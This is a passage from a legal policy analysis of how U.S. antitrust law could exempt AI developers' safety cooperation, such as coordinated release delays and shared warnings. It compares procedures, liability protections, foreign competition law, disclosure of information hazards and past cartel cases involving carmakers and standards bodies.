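The hardest case is an agreement to delay release for a long time, starting immediately. If two developers discover a serious danger just before releasing models, each could hold back alone for a while, but without a promise from the other, probably not for the full 90 days of a review. Australian-style interim protection solves this problem better than a shorter review deadline.

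### Who should decide

Evaluating a delay requires two kinds of knowledge that no American agency combines. The Antitrust Division can estimate what customers lose when two companies stop competing for four months, but it has little basis for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether four months is long enough to fix the problem. A government laboratory that tests models might confirm that the danger is real but not notice that the delay ends on the day one of the companies had already planned to launch.

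Under both the export law and the medical law, a department that knows the industry shares the work with the Attorney General, who can block the result. An AI statute could do the same but define the roles more precisely. A technical body would answer factual questions in writing: whether the tests show the ability, which models have it, and how long the repair should take. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, would then decide whether a shorter or narrower restriction would be enough.

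The obvious technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce also promotes American industry, and the Agriculture Department's record with farm cooperatives shows the risk of having a department supervise an industry it promotes. This conflict of interest matters less if the center only reports facts and another department decides.

Political favoritism is the main risk of prior approval. Permission to delay a model could be worth a great deal to a developer that has fallen behind, and refusing it could hurt a company that has criticized the president. An official could also ask for something unrelated in return for approval. Notice reduces this risk because it protects companies without requiring anyone's permission, but the Attorney General can still choose whose delay to challenge in court.

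An administration's policy, as well as favoritism, can affect which agreements it approves. The current administration is suspicious of the companies' request for an exemption, so it might refuse almost any coordinated delay, while a later one might approve nearly all of them. The choice of procedure will therefore partly decide how many delays happen. This gives people who think a pause may be urgently needed a reason to prefer notice, and those who fear a cartel a reason to prefer approval.

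The export rules contain some good protections against abuse of discretion. Commerce must give written reasons when it refuses a certificate, and anyone harmed by a final decision has 30 days to ask a federal court to set it aside. An AI statute should give customers and smaller competitors, as well as applicants, the same right to go to court. The Shipping Act goes further and requires the regulator to persuade a judge in order to block an agreement. But this puts the burden of proof on the regulator, which is hard to justify when competitors are agreeing to withhold a product.

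### Matching the procedure to the conduct

A single procedure for all safety agreements would be too slow for warnings or too lax for long delays. A better statute would use several:

| Conduct | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Warnings, jailbreaks and emergency technical help | Self-assessment, with a record of what the companies exchanged |
| Standing programs, such as tests of unreleased models | Self-assessment, with an optional certificate |
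| The first 45 days of a coordinated delay | Notice, with immediate protection |
| Any longer delay | Prior approval |

The optional certificate is for companies whose lawyers want more reassurance. A startup could ask for one before giving OpenAI access to its unreleased model, while companies that were comfortable with the law could go ahead without one.

Forty-five days would be enough for a review on the medical law's schedule, which takes at most five weeks. Companies that wanted a longer delay would apply on the day they sent their notice and include the agreement, the test results, a list of the models and an end date. If the Attorney General refused, they would have to end the agreement but keep their protection for the days they had already waited. If the Attorney General missed the deadline, the companies could ask a court to order a decision. Silence should not count as approval,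 because an overworked or indifferent office could then allow a long output restriction without reading the file.

Companies might try to file one 45-day notice after another. Congress could prevent this by allowing only one notice for the same models and the same danger, unless new tests showed the problem was materially worse. Even one notice could be misused, since a 45-day delay starting in November would keep a rival's model off the market for the holiday season. But the Justice Department would have the evidence from the first day, and could ask a court to end the delay early if the evidence did not support it.

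## Setting the strength of the protection

Whichever procedure Congress chooses, it also has to decide how much protection that procedure gives a company. A statute can eliminate liability or only reduce what a company pays if it loses a lawsuit.

### What a losing defendant pays

A company that loses a private antitrust suit owes:

liability = 3 × the loss + the plaintiff's legal fees

The loss includes the harm from every participant's sales, and each defendant is liable for the whole amount, so the plaintiffs can collect everything from one company. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a defendant that pays has no right to contribution, meaning it cannot make the other participants repay their shares. The Court left it to Congress to create such a right.

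These rules push defendants to settle. When one company settles, courts subtract its payment only after trebling the loss, and the remaining defendants are liable for the rest. A startup that joined a safety agreement with Google and OpenAI could owe money for losses that those two companies' customers suffered, so it might settle even if it expected to win.

A lawyer who is deciding whether to approve an agreement also has to consider how likely the company is to lose, and what it would spend on its own defense, which it normally cannot recover even if it wins. The lawyer is roughly estimating:

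expected cost = chance of losing × liability + the company's own legal costs

### From full immunity to fee awards

The Shipping Act gives ocean carriers full antitrust immunity once their agreement takes effect. A slightly weaker protection blocks damages but not injunctions. The *Local Government Antitrust Act of 1984* (U.S. Congress, 1984) prevents anyone from recovering damages, interest, costs or legal fees from a local government through the usual antitrust damages suits. If a town illegally favors one ambulance company, a court can still order it to stop.

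An affirmative defense, such as the one in the Defense Production Act, can protect a company as fully as immunity does, but only if the company proves that it qualifies.

A presumption of legality puts that burden on the plaintiff. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 uses one for hospital committees that discipline doctors. Committee members may compete with the doctor they are judging. Courts presume that the committee reasonably believed it was improving care, made a reasonable effort to learn the facts, and treated the doctor fairly. The doctor has to show that this presumption is probably wrong.

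The NCRPA contains the three weakest forms of protection: detrebling, a guaranteed rule of reason, and fee awards to some winning defendants. Detrebling saves a company somewhat less than two-thirds of the damages because the company also owes interest, normally from the date of the first injury.

| Form | Example | Part of the formulas that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Shipping Act | The chance of losing falls almost to zero |
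| Immunity from damages but not injunctions | Local Government Antitrust Act | The loss and the fees in a damages suit disappear; a court can still stop the conduct |
| Affirmative defense | Defense Production Act | Liability disappears if the company proves the defense; its own legal costs remain |
| Presumption of legality | Health Care Quality Improvement Act | The chance of losing falls |
| Detrebling | NCRPA, after notification | The multiplier falls from three to one |
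| Guaranteed rule of reason | NCRPA | The chance of losing falls; the amount stays the same |
| Fee awards to winning defendants | NCRPA, for baseless claims | The company recovers its own legal costs |

The ranking is approximate, because a presumption that is hard to rebut can give more protection than a defense that is hard to prove. Congress can also combine several forms. For example, according to the U.S. Code, an exporter that follows its certificate of review faces no criminal charges or ordinary antitrust suits. An injured person can still sue for an injunction or actual damages if the exporter's conduct fails the certificate law's own standards. Courts presume that the conduct meets those standards, and a plaintiff who loses on that point must pay the exporter's legal costs, even if the claim was reasonable.

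None of the seven forms directly changes the rule that each defendant is liable for the whole loss. Congress has relaxed that rule for companies that confess to a cartel and receive leniency from the Justice Department. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on recovery*, such a company pays only the actual damages its own sales caused, if it helps the plaintiffs. It would be odd to treat a startup that joined a safety program in good faith more harshly than a price fixer that confessed. A similar limit in an AI statute would cost plaintiffs little if the other participants could still pay.

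Weaker forms of protection may be enough for conduct that is already lawful. According to the U.S. Code, when Congress expanded the NCRPA in 1993, it found that companies might have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to useful cooperation. Developers who share jailbreaks are probably in the same position. A guaranteed rule of reason and lower damages would reduce the cost of a mistake without protecting much harmful conduct.

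A coordinated delay needs protection from injunctions, because an injunction would end the delay and allow the release of the models that the companies were trying to hold back. An injunction can do little harm once an engineer has warned a rival about a flaw, so a company that shares such a warning mainly fears having to pay damages later. The Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft, which Felstead describes, would have let the Justice Department and the FTC stop anticompetitive conduct despite the exemption. That power would have done little harm in the draft, which covered only information and assistance. In a statute that also covered delays, it would let either agency end a delay on competition grounds alone.

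### What a company must prove under the 2026 bill

The 2026 bill uses an affirmative defense. Under the U.S. Senate text, a company must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. The delay clause mentions only purpose, but the section on proof requires good faith for delays too.

The defense applies in "any action or proceeding" under the antitrust laws, including a criminal trial. Prosecutors would still have to prove the illegal agreement beyond a reasonable doubt. The bill does not specify who must prove that a company gave proper notice or kept adequate controls on shared information. A court would probably require the company to prove both, since it is claiming the exemption.

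This protection is all or nothing. A company that proves its case owes nothing, but if a jury decides that profit was a substantial second motive, the company faces treble damages and perhaps per se condemnation, even if its concern about safety was real. The bill does not limit damages to actual losses or guarantee rule-of-reason review in that situation, and the NCRPA does not cover delays.

Congress has tried a similar burden before, as *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020) describes. In 1950 the Defense Production Act gave companies immunity for anything the president asked them to do under a voluntary agreement. Within a year the government had approved 30 agreements, including some with makers of tanks and artillery shells. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defense and required companies to prove their good faith. It dropped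 that requirement in 1991, when a House report called it "unique, vague and unreasonably difficult".

Today, a company using that defense must show that it followed the Act, its regulations and the terms of the agreement. It loses the defense if the other side shows that it acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. (The Congressional Research Service lists the absence of that purpose among the things a company must show, but the statute puts the burden on its opponent.)

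The 2026 bill therefore restores a burden that Congress found unworkable and adds a second one, exclusive purpose. This is easier to defend than it sounds, because the government approves and supervises agreements under the Defense Production Act and so has already examined what the companies are doing and why before anyone sues. The 2026 bill requires no such review, so a court may be the first to check.

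### When the Justice Department can still win an injunction

If an agreement would violate ordinary antitrust law, the Attorney General can win an injunction against it when the companies fail to prove their defense or when, despite their good motives, the agreement is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

Suppose several developers agree to stop testing whether their models can design viruses, because the tests could produce dangerous instructions. Fewer people would see such instructions, but the developers might release models whose abilities they did not understand. If the Attorney General persuaded a judge that releasing such models was the greater danger, the judge could end the agreement despite the developers' good intentions.

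The two routes affect private lawsuits very differently. An injunction based on increased risk leaves the exemption in place for other cases, so the companies could still use the exemption against customers who sued for damages. But if a court found that the companies had not proved good faith, customers could probably rely on that finding in their own suits, because courts often do not let a party reargue an issue it has lost. A government suit that asked only for an injunction could therefore lead to treble damages.

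Congress could let officials challenge agreements that harm competition without letting them block every expensive delay. The export law allows the Attorney General to stop certified conduct that threatens "clear and irreparable harm to the national interest". An AI statute could allow an injunction when the harm to customers is clearly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. A court could then stop a sincere agreement that withheld widely used models because of a minor danger. The 2026 bill would not allow this.

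### Whether a defense gives lawyers enough certainty

A defense is of limited use to a lawyer predicting the outcome of a case. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, and the plaintiff does not have to mention evidence for the defense. The company's next opportunity to end the case usually comes after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. The judge can then decide the case without a trial only if there is no genuine dispute about the important facts.

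Purpose is especially hard to settle early in a case. In *Poller v. CBS* (1962), the Supreme Court warned judges against deciding complex antitrust cases without a trial when motive and intent play leading roles. Later decisions made it easier to end weak cases before trial, but a plaintiff who found a message from a sales manager welcoming a delay would have a good argument for letting a jury decide the purpose. A company that cited its lawyers' advice as proof of good faith might also have to disclose that advice.

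The defense makes a sincere company less likely to lose a lawsuit but may do little to reduce its legal costs. That is probably acceptable for a warning about a jailbreak, because few people would sue over one and the message would show its purpose. The defense offers much less reassurance for a coordinated delay, which affects many customers and gives them a reason to sue.

Supporters accept this uncertainty because the burden of proof helps keep cartels out. Just Security lists it first among the bill's safeguards. The burden also makes practical sense because the companies have the messages, test results and minutes that show why they acted, while a customer may know only that a model was not released. Government approval could provide more certainty, but supporters want companies to be able to act immediately.

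A better-designed defense could provide more of both for information sharing. Courts applying the hospital law ask whether a committee's belief was objectively reasonable. In *Austin v. McNamara* (1992), a federal appeals court held that evidence of the reviewers' hostility toward a surgeon did not matter under this test, and it upheld a judgment entered for them without a trial. An AI statute could likewise presume that a warning was lawful if a reasonable developer with the same information would have thought it helped reduce a covered risk. A plaintiff would then have to challenge the contents of the warning instead of looking for bad motives.

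This presumption would be too generous for a delay that no official had examined. It would be more appropriate after the Attorney General had approved the agreement, as with exporters' certificates. For the period before approval, Congress could keep the affirmative defense. If a company gave honest notice and acted in good faith but failed to prove an exclusive purpose, Congress could limit damages to the actual loss. Customers would still receive full compensation, and a sincere company would have less reason to fear how a jury would view its mixed motives.

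### Which American plaintiffs the protection binds

Under the 2026 bill, qualifying conduct does not violate the antitrust laws, so a company that proves its defense is protected against the FTC, private plaintiffs and states suing under federal law.

Protection against state antitrust law depends on a definition that the sponsors borrowed from CISA 2015. The definition includes state antitrust laws only to the extent that they are "consistent" with the federal ones. A plaintiff could argue that a stricter state law is inconsistent with federal law, so the exemption does not cover it. If that argument succeeded, companies would lack protection from the state laws they most needed it for.

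The sponsors tried to prevent this argument by adding that the laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". A company can usually obey both a strict law and a lenient one, so on a natural reading most stricter state laws do not conflict and the exemption covers them. But lawyers also use "conflict" for a state law that frustrates a federal policy, so the wording could still be litigated. The NCRPA uses simpler wording, "any State law similar to the antitrust laws". CISA 2015 also expressly overrides state laws that restrict the activities it authorizes, but the sponsors did not copy that provision.

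Other state claims are a bigger gap. Lawyers who bring antitrust class actions often add claims for consumer protection violations or unjust enrichment (keeping money that the defendant ought to return). Toto and colleagues concede that the defense in the Defense Production Act arguably does not cover these claims, but they think courts should extend it to any claim that merely substitutes for an antitrust claim. They cite a 2015 drug case in which a federal judge criticized plaintiffs for combining state claims to avoid the limits of antitrust law.

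The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful. It notes that the Act's definition of antitrust law leaves out "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", the usual subject of consumer protection law. It also cites a case over generic drug prices in which a court allowed antitrust and consumer protection claims to proceed together. Its reading of the statute seems the better one. The 2026 bill has the same weakness because the definition it borrows also covers only antitrust law and unfair methods of competition.

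To solve this, the statute could bar state claims that depend on the agreement's effect on competition but still allow claims about false statements. Congress should not block every consumer claim. If a developer promised subscribers a new model by June after secretly agreeing to hold it until December, the subscribers would have a real complaint about deception.

The bill also does not state whether it applies to pending lawsuits, such as *Buist*. Under the 1984 law for local governments, a defendant in a pending case had to persuade the court to apply the new protection, and the court considered how far the case had progressed. An AI statute needs a similar rule or a statement that it covers only later conduct.

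### What European and British law would still forbid

An American exemption does not bind foreign authorities. The European Union and the United Kingdom can apply their competition laws to American companies whose agreements affect their markets, and a worldwide delay would affect both markets.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A promise not to release a model limits production, and a promise not to train one limits technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Customers can also sue, but they recover their actual loss plus interest instead of treble damages, and a defendant that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others.

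Good intentions are a weak defense under EU competition law too. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter, which they said would rescue it from a crisis. The Court held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, and that the processors' reasons could count only under the treaty's separate exemption. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had not fixed prices, so an agreement that only slows technical progress can break the law. AI developers could reply that their agreement would make people safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement left the public with dirtier air, but they would have to make that argument under the exemption.

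To use the exemption, companies must prove that:

- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- each restriction is indispensable;
- the agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

This test leaves more room for safety than the American rule of reason does. The Commission accepts some benefits to society if the people who benefit largely overlap with the product's customers. Preventing a pandemic would benefit almost every AI user, so developers could make a serious case for a short delay in response to a specific biological danger. They would have more trouble showing that a general slowdown was indispensable, and the last condition would be hard to meet if all the leading developers joined.

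Joint research is much easier to defend. Felstead quotes a 2023 EU regulation, which recognizes that joint research is most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. The regulation automatically exempts qualifying research agreements between competitors that together hold no more than 25% of the market. The partners must have access to the final results and generally may not limit output or sales. The largest developers might exceed 25%, but they could still argue that joint testing meets the treaty's four conditions. Sharing technical warnings should raise little concern if the companies leave out prices, release dates and other commercial plans.

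British law contains a very similar prohibition, exemption and maximum fine. It also lets ministers exclude agreements from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", a power that could match an American safe harbor. They used it in 2020 to let supermarkets cooperate during the pandemic. Developers who wanted to delay a model in both countries could ask for a British order while they sought American protection.

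Individual managers face a further risk in Britain, where agreeing with competitors to limit supply can lead to up to five years in prison. The offense does not apply if the companies arrange to publish the required details before carrying out the agreement. Under the 2026 bill, the Justice Department must keep a notice of delay secret, but the companies may publish the details themselves, and their British managers would have a strong reason to insist that they do.

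## Deciding what the public gets to see

The 2026 bill lets customers sue over a delay it does not protect, but they can sue only if they know about the agreement. Smaller developers need the same information, as do legislators who want to know whether the law is working. Publishing everything, however, would be dangerous. If three developers hold back their models because of a new method for making a virus more contagious, the test results that justify the delay could also help someone use the method. This kind of risk, which comes from spreading true information, is called an information hazard.

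The conflict is narrower than it first seems, because people can usually challenge a delay without knowing the facts that would help an attacker.

| Fact | Who needs it | Danger in publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| That an agreement exists | Anyone deciding whether to sue or investigate | Usually small, though it may hint at a new dangerous ability |
| The parties | Customers and rivals | Thieves learn which companies hold the models |
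| The restrictions and their dates | Customers, and courts measuring the harm | Competitors learn when new models may arrive |
| The stated reason | Legislators judging whether the delay is excessive | Depends on how specific it is |
| The technical evidence | Officials checking whether the danger is real | Often serious |

### What NCRPA notices reveal

Companies that want the NCRPA's limit on damages must disclose some information publicly. MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI systems, files these disclosures. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026) lists five companies and 13 individuals who had joined the group and two companies that had left, and reports no change in its planned work. The notice does not describe how the tests work.

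The rest of a filing stays confidential. Under the U.S. Code (2011), nobody can obtain it through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request federal records. The same protection covers what the agencies learn in any antitrust investigation of the venture. The material can still be disclosed in court, subject to any protective order. Companies see the notice before it is published and may withdraw their filing, but they then lose the limit on damages.

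The weakness is that notices can appear late. The deadline for publication is 30 days, but the MLCommons notice appeared 56 days after the group filed. The same page of the Federal Register shows that a medical manufacturing consortium filed in July 2025 and waited 180 days for its notice, although a government shutdown that autumn may explain part of the wait. Late publication doesn't hurt the companies, because a missed deadline does not delay their protection, and the law bars courts from reviewing what the agencies do or fail to do with a filing. If an AI statute worked this way, customers might not hear that companies had agreed to a 90-day delay until it was over. Companies should have to publish the notice themselves on the first day, as a condition of protection.

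### The secrecy clause in the 2026 bill

The U.S. Senate text requires the Justice Department to withhold a notice of delay from the public, along with anything derived from it that would reveal its substance. The Department may not release even the companies' names.

Ordinary FOIA rules would probably work better. They already exempt confidential business information, which should cover most test results, but they require an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Under the bill, a request for a notice of delay would fail even if the contents were harmless. Watchdog groups rely on FOIA. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit, was in court in September over FOIA requests about AI.

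The summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists advance notice to the Department among the bill's safeguards but doesn't mention that the notice is secret. Just Security also counts notice as a safeguard, and nothing on its list would inform the public. Notice to one agency is a check on companies only if that agency is willing to act. The earlier House amendment, which required notice to the FTC as well as the Department, had almost the same secrecy clause.

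Private plaintiffs can still sue despite secrecy, and a company that relies on the exemption in court would probably have to produce its notice. But plaintiffs have to suspect an agreement before they would sue and get the notice. They normally have four years to sue, and some of that time could pass before they learned anything.

The clause also lets the government use the notice "solely" to seek an injunction. Some limit of this kind makes sense, because if prosecutors could quote the notice in a criminal trial, or give it to state attorneys general for their own suits, lawyers would advise companies to write as little as possible.

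But the word "solely" prevents much more than that. If a notice revealed that several models can help design a dangerous virus, the Department could not pass the warning to health officials so they could prepare. If a company lied in a notice, it could argue that prosecutors may not use the notice to charge it with lying. The limit could also obstruct oversight by Congress. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress, but a Department that preferred not to answer Congress's questions could claim that the bill forbids it to use the notices to do so.

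### What the sponsors took from CISA 2015

The bill's wording on secrecy closely follows CISA 2015. That act exempts threat information that companies share with the federal government from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws. Companies can label the information as proprietary, and they keep any trade secret protection when they share it.

But CISA 2015 gives officials more room to act on the information they receive. They may use it for cybersecurity, to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute certain crimes, including identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. They generally may not use it to regulate companies' lawful activities, though it may inform cybersecurity rules. If a company's warning pointed to an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, officials could use it to stop the attack.

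In October 2015, Senator Patrick Leahy tried to remove the FOIA exemption, according to the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015). He argued that existing exemptions already protected most sensitive material, and objected that the Intelligence Committee had added the new one in a closed session. Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that hackers could exploit the information and that companies needed the exemption to encourage them to share it. The Senate rejected Leahy's amendment by 59 votes to 37. Campaign for Accountability's *Policy Positions* records, however, that a coalition thanked Leahy for getting a separate provision removed, one it considered the biggest threat to FOIA in recent years.

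Others worried about what the government would do with the information. The statute limits officials to a closed list of uses, though the list is long. The Intercept's *Last-Minute Budget Bill Allows New Privacy-Invading Surveillance in the Name of Cybersecurity* (2015) exaggerated when it complained that officials could use the information for any purpose.

Companies still care about the exemption. Axios' *Congress puts up last-minute roadblocks for cyber threat info-sharing* (2025) reported an industry uproar over Senator Rand Paul's draft renewal of the law, which dropped the explicit FOIA protection. The draft also weakened liability protection, so the reaction does not show how much companies valued secrecy alone.

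Feinstein's argument is convincing for a malware signature, which is useful to hackers and of little interest to customers. It is much weaker for a notice that competitors have agreed to withhold a product. CISA 2015 also balances its secrecy by requiring official reports on, among other things, how often the government used shared information in prosecutions and how the sharing affected privacy. Inspectors general have published yearly totals that show participation falling, without publishing the threat data. The 2026 bill copies the secrecy but requires no reports.

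### How security researchers delay publication

People who find flaws in software have faced this conflict for decades. They usually tell the maker privately, set a deadline for a repair, and then publish. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, normally waits 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If a maker meets the deadline, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the repair.

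The deadline protects users for a while and pressures the maker to release a repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Its deadline may have contributed, but the figures do not isolate the deadline's effect from that of other improvements.

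Publication also helps attackers. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) examined 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks had lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy had not kept users safe. But after disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

These results support keeping a problem secret temporarily if somebody is using the time to fix it. Developers can block many jailbreaks by retraining a model or adding a filter, but a method for making a virus stays dangerous after every developer has repaired its models. A statute should therefore set a firm date for publishing the agreement, but keep technical evidence secret until it is no longer dangerous.

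### A design with four levels of disclosure

| Level | Contents | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Parties, models, restriction, start and end dates, general type of risk | Everyone | The day the delay starts |
| Sealed annex | Test results, the specific ability and how testers triggered it | Cleared officials; courts under a protective order | With the notice |
| Later release | The full agreement, the reasons for it and a summary of the tests | Everyone | 90 days after the delay ends, or a year after it starts if that is sooner |
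| Yearly report | Number and length of delays, official decisions, whether the dangers proved real | Congress, with a public version | Every year |

The public notice would give customers enough information to object. The four-year period for filing private suits should start no earlier than the day the notice is published.

The annex would go to the Justice Department, the FTC and the technical body that checks the evidence, each of which would need staff with security clearances. The statute should let these bodies warn any agency that could reduce the danger and use a false statement against the company that made it. It should still bar prosecutors from using an honest notice as evidence of the agreement it describes. Plaintiffs' lawyers need some access too, or a company could win with evidence that its opponents had never seen. A judge could let cleared lawyers read the annex under a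 protective order.

For the later release, publication should be the default. A company that wanted to keep a passage secret would have to persuade officials that it was still dangerous, and the officials would review the decision every year. Embarrassment to the company would not justify secrecy. Without this rule, companies could label almost any awkward fact an information hazard.

The yearly report has a precedent in the NCRPA. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress in 1993 required reports listing the ventures that had filed, their members and purposes, and any antitrust cases the government had brought over them. An AI version should also record how often companies extended a delay and how often later tests confirmed the original danger. A classified section could give members of Congress the details behind those numbers.

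### When the announcement is a clue

Suppose three developers discover that their new models can break into a controller that many water plants use. They agree to withhold the models for 60 days while the manufacturer repairs the controller. The public notice lists the type of risk as offensive cyber weapons.

Attackers would learn that three companies have models worth stealing and that they themselves have about 60 days to use any similar ability, but not which controller to attack. This is a real drawback, but probably a tolerable one, because attackers already expect AI models to become better at hacking. According to Just Security, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners early access to its Mythos model, which was a large advance in hacking ability, so that they could strengthen their defenses. The public knew about that restricted release.

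A closer comparison is Project Zero, which in 2025 began a trial of announcing flaws about a week after reporting them. It publishes the maker's name, the product and the disclosure deadline, but no technical details. The team judged that this would not materially help attackers. But people already assume that large programs contain flaws, so these announcements reveal less than news of an unexpected AI ability would.

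A biological discovery could be harder to announce safely. If the models had found a way around a vaccine that experts thought was impossible to evade, the word "biological" in the notice might encourage a hostile laboratory to resume work it had abandoned. In that case, the notice could state only that the danger is on the statute's list. If even that revealed too much, the Attorney General could postpone the notice for up to 45 days on the technical body's written advice. The FTC and the leaders of the responsible congressional committees would still learn of the delay immediately. The postponement would end automatically, and customers could then sue over losses from the whole period.

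Keeping the agreement secret for longer would be hard to justify. It would also be difficult, because many employees would know about the agreement and customers would notice if three companies all missed their expected launches.

### Notices that help competitors coordinate

Competitors read public notices too. Felstead warns that sharing projected release dates can help companies coordinate without an explicit agreement. If a fourth developer learns that its three main rivals will release nothing before June, it may delay its own model or charge higher prices until then.

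Making company information public can weaken competition. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete producers charged, hoping to help buyers. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and suggests that the figures weakened competition by showing each producer what the others were charging. Companies can also use public information to negotiate prices with each other. In 1992 the US Justice Department sued eight airlines, alleging that they had used a shared fare database to propose future price increases and respond to each other's proposals.

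The Danish case is a strong argument against regularly publishing each company's commercial details, but a weaker one against announcing an occasional delay. The companies in the agreement already know its dates, so hiding the dates from the public would not stop them from coordinating. If the delay is announced, a company outside the agreement might also release its model sooner to win their customers.

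A standard form would reduce the remaining risk. It should include the date the restriction ends, but no planned launch dates, prices or revenue forecasts. It should also exclude conditional promises, such as an offer to wait longer if another developer joins, because a rival could accept that offer just by holding back its own model. The statute would still need separate limits on the business secrets members exchange in private.

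## Keeping a safety agreement from becoming a cartel

Public notice reveals that an agreement exists, but companies can still misuse the agreement. Cases involving carmakers and technical standards bodies show how cooperation on safety or technology can hide a restraint on competition or become one.

### American carmakers and pollution controls

In the 1960s the federal government encouraged American carmakers to work together on devices that would reduce exhaust fumes. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for using this cooperation to slow the devices down. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* described the main allegations, some of which went back to 1953:

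- The companies could have installed a part that feeds unburned gasoline back into the engine a year earlier than they did, but agreed to wait. The part cost customers $5 to $10.
- Executives falsely said it was "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. They installed them only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.
- The carmakers used a patent-sharing agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for pollution-control patents.

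The carmakers denied all of this, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the joint work that the government wanted. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the companies settled the civil case without admitting liability, so no court decided who was right. States, cities and others seeking treble damages tried to force a trial or an admission, but the judge refused to let them join the case.

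The Justice Department kept the evidence, and private plaintiffs could subpoena it if they showed good cause. Even so, the plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. To prove one, they would have had to show when the pollution-control devices would have arrived without the agreement, which outsiders seldom know.

The 1969 settlement stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about their emissions technology and from presenting a united front to regulators. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the Justice Department agreed to relax the settlement in 1981, but the judge set that agreement aside because the Department had not published the explanation required by law. The U.S. District Court for the Central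 District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed joint research but still banned agreements to delay installing a device. An AI statute could likewise allow joint research but ban agreements on timing.

### European carmakers and clean diesel

The European case is better established, because Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen all admitted taking part. Many diesel cars inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A larger tank lets a car use more fluid between refills, but it takes up space. From June 2009 to October 2014 the companies held regular technical meetings about this system. They agreed on tank sizes and exchanged commercially sensitive information, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). Each company then knew that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required.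 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's antitrust chief, said the companies already had the technology to exceed the legal requirements, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

When the European Commission fined car manufacturers €875 million, it treated an agreement on technical development as a cartel for the first time. It cut all the fines by 20% because the theory was new, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel.

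The Commission objected to only some of what the engineers had done together. It told the companies, for example, that standardizing the filler neck of the AdBlue tank raised no concerns. A common filler neck makes refilling easier and leaves each company free to build a cleaner car, whereas a common tank size discourages companies from building one.

AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing on a maximum level of safety. Suppose several companies promise to run one shared test for biological risks and no others, so that none has to pay for more. This agreement would look like a safety standard but would stop a careful developer from doing better. The 2026 bill might even protect it, because the bill's delay clause covers agreements to limit testing and evaluation. A statute should treat every shared safety standard as a minimum and should not protect a promise not to exceed it,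 except where a test is itself dangerous.

### How competitors captured two standards bodies

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a small company had developed a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel after a short delay when the water ran low. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the Society's boiler safety code. McDonnell & Miller planned a letter asking the Society whether such a delay was acceptable, and discussed it with the subcommittee's chairman, who then drafted the Society's reply. The reply implied that the device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed it to customers.

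The Supreme Court held the Society liable, even though it had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the scheme. The justices reasoned that liability would encourage the Society to prevent such abuse. A statute that gave an AI safety forum full immunity would remove this incentive, so the forum should keep its protection only if it enforces rules on conflicts of interest.

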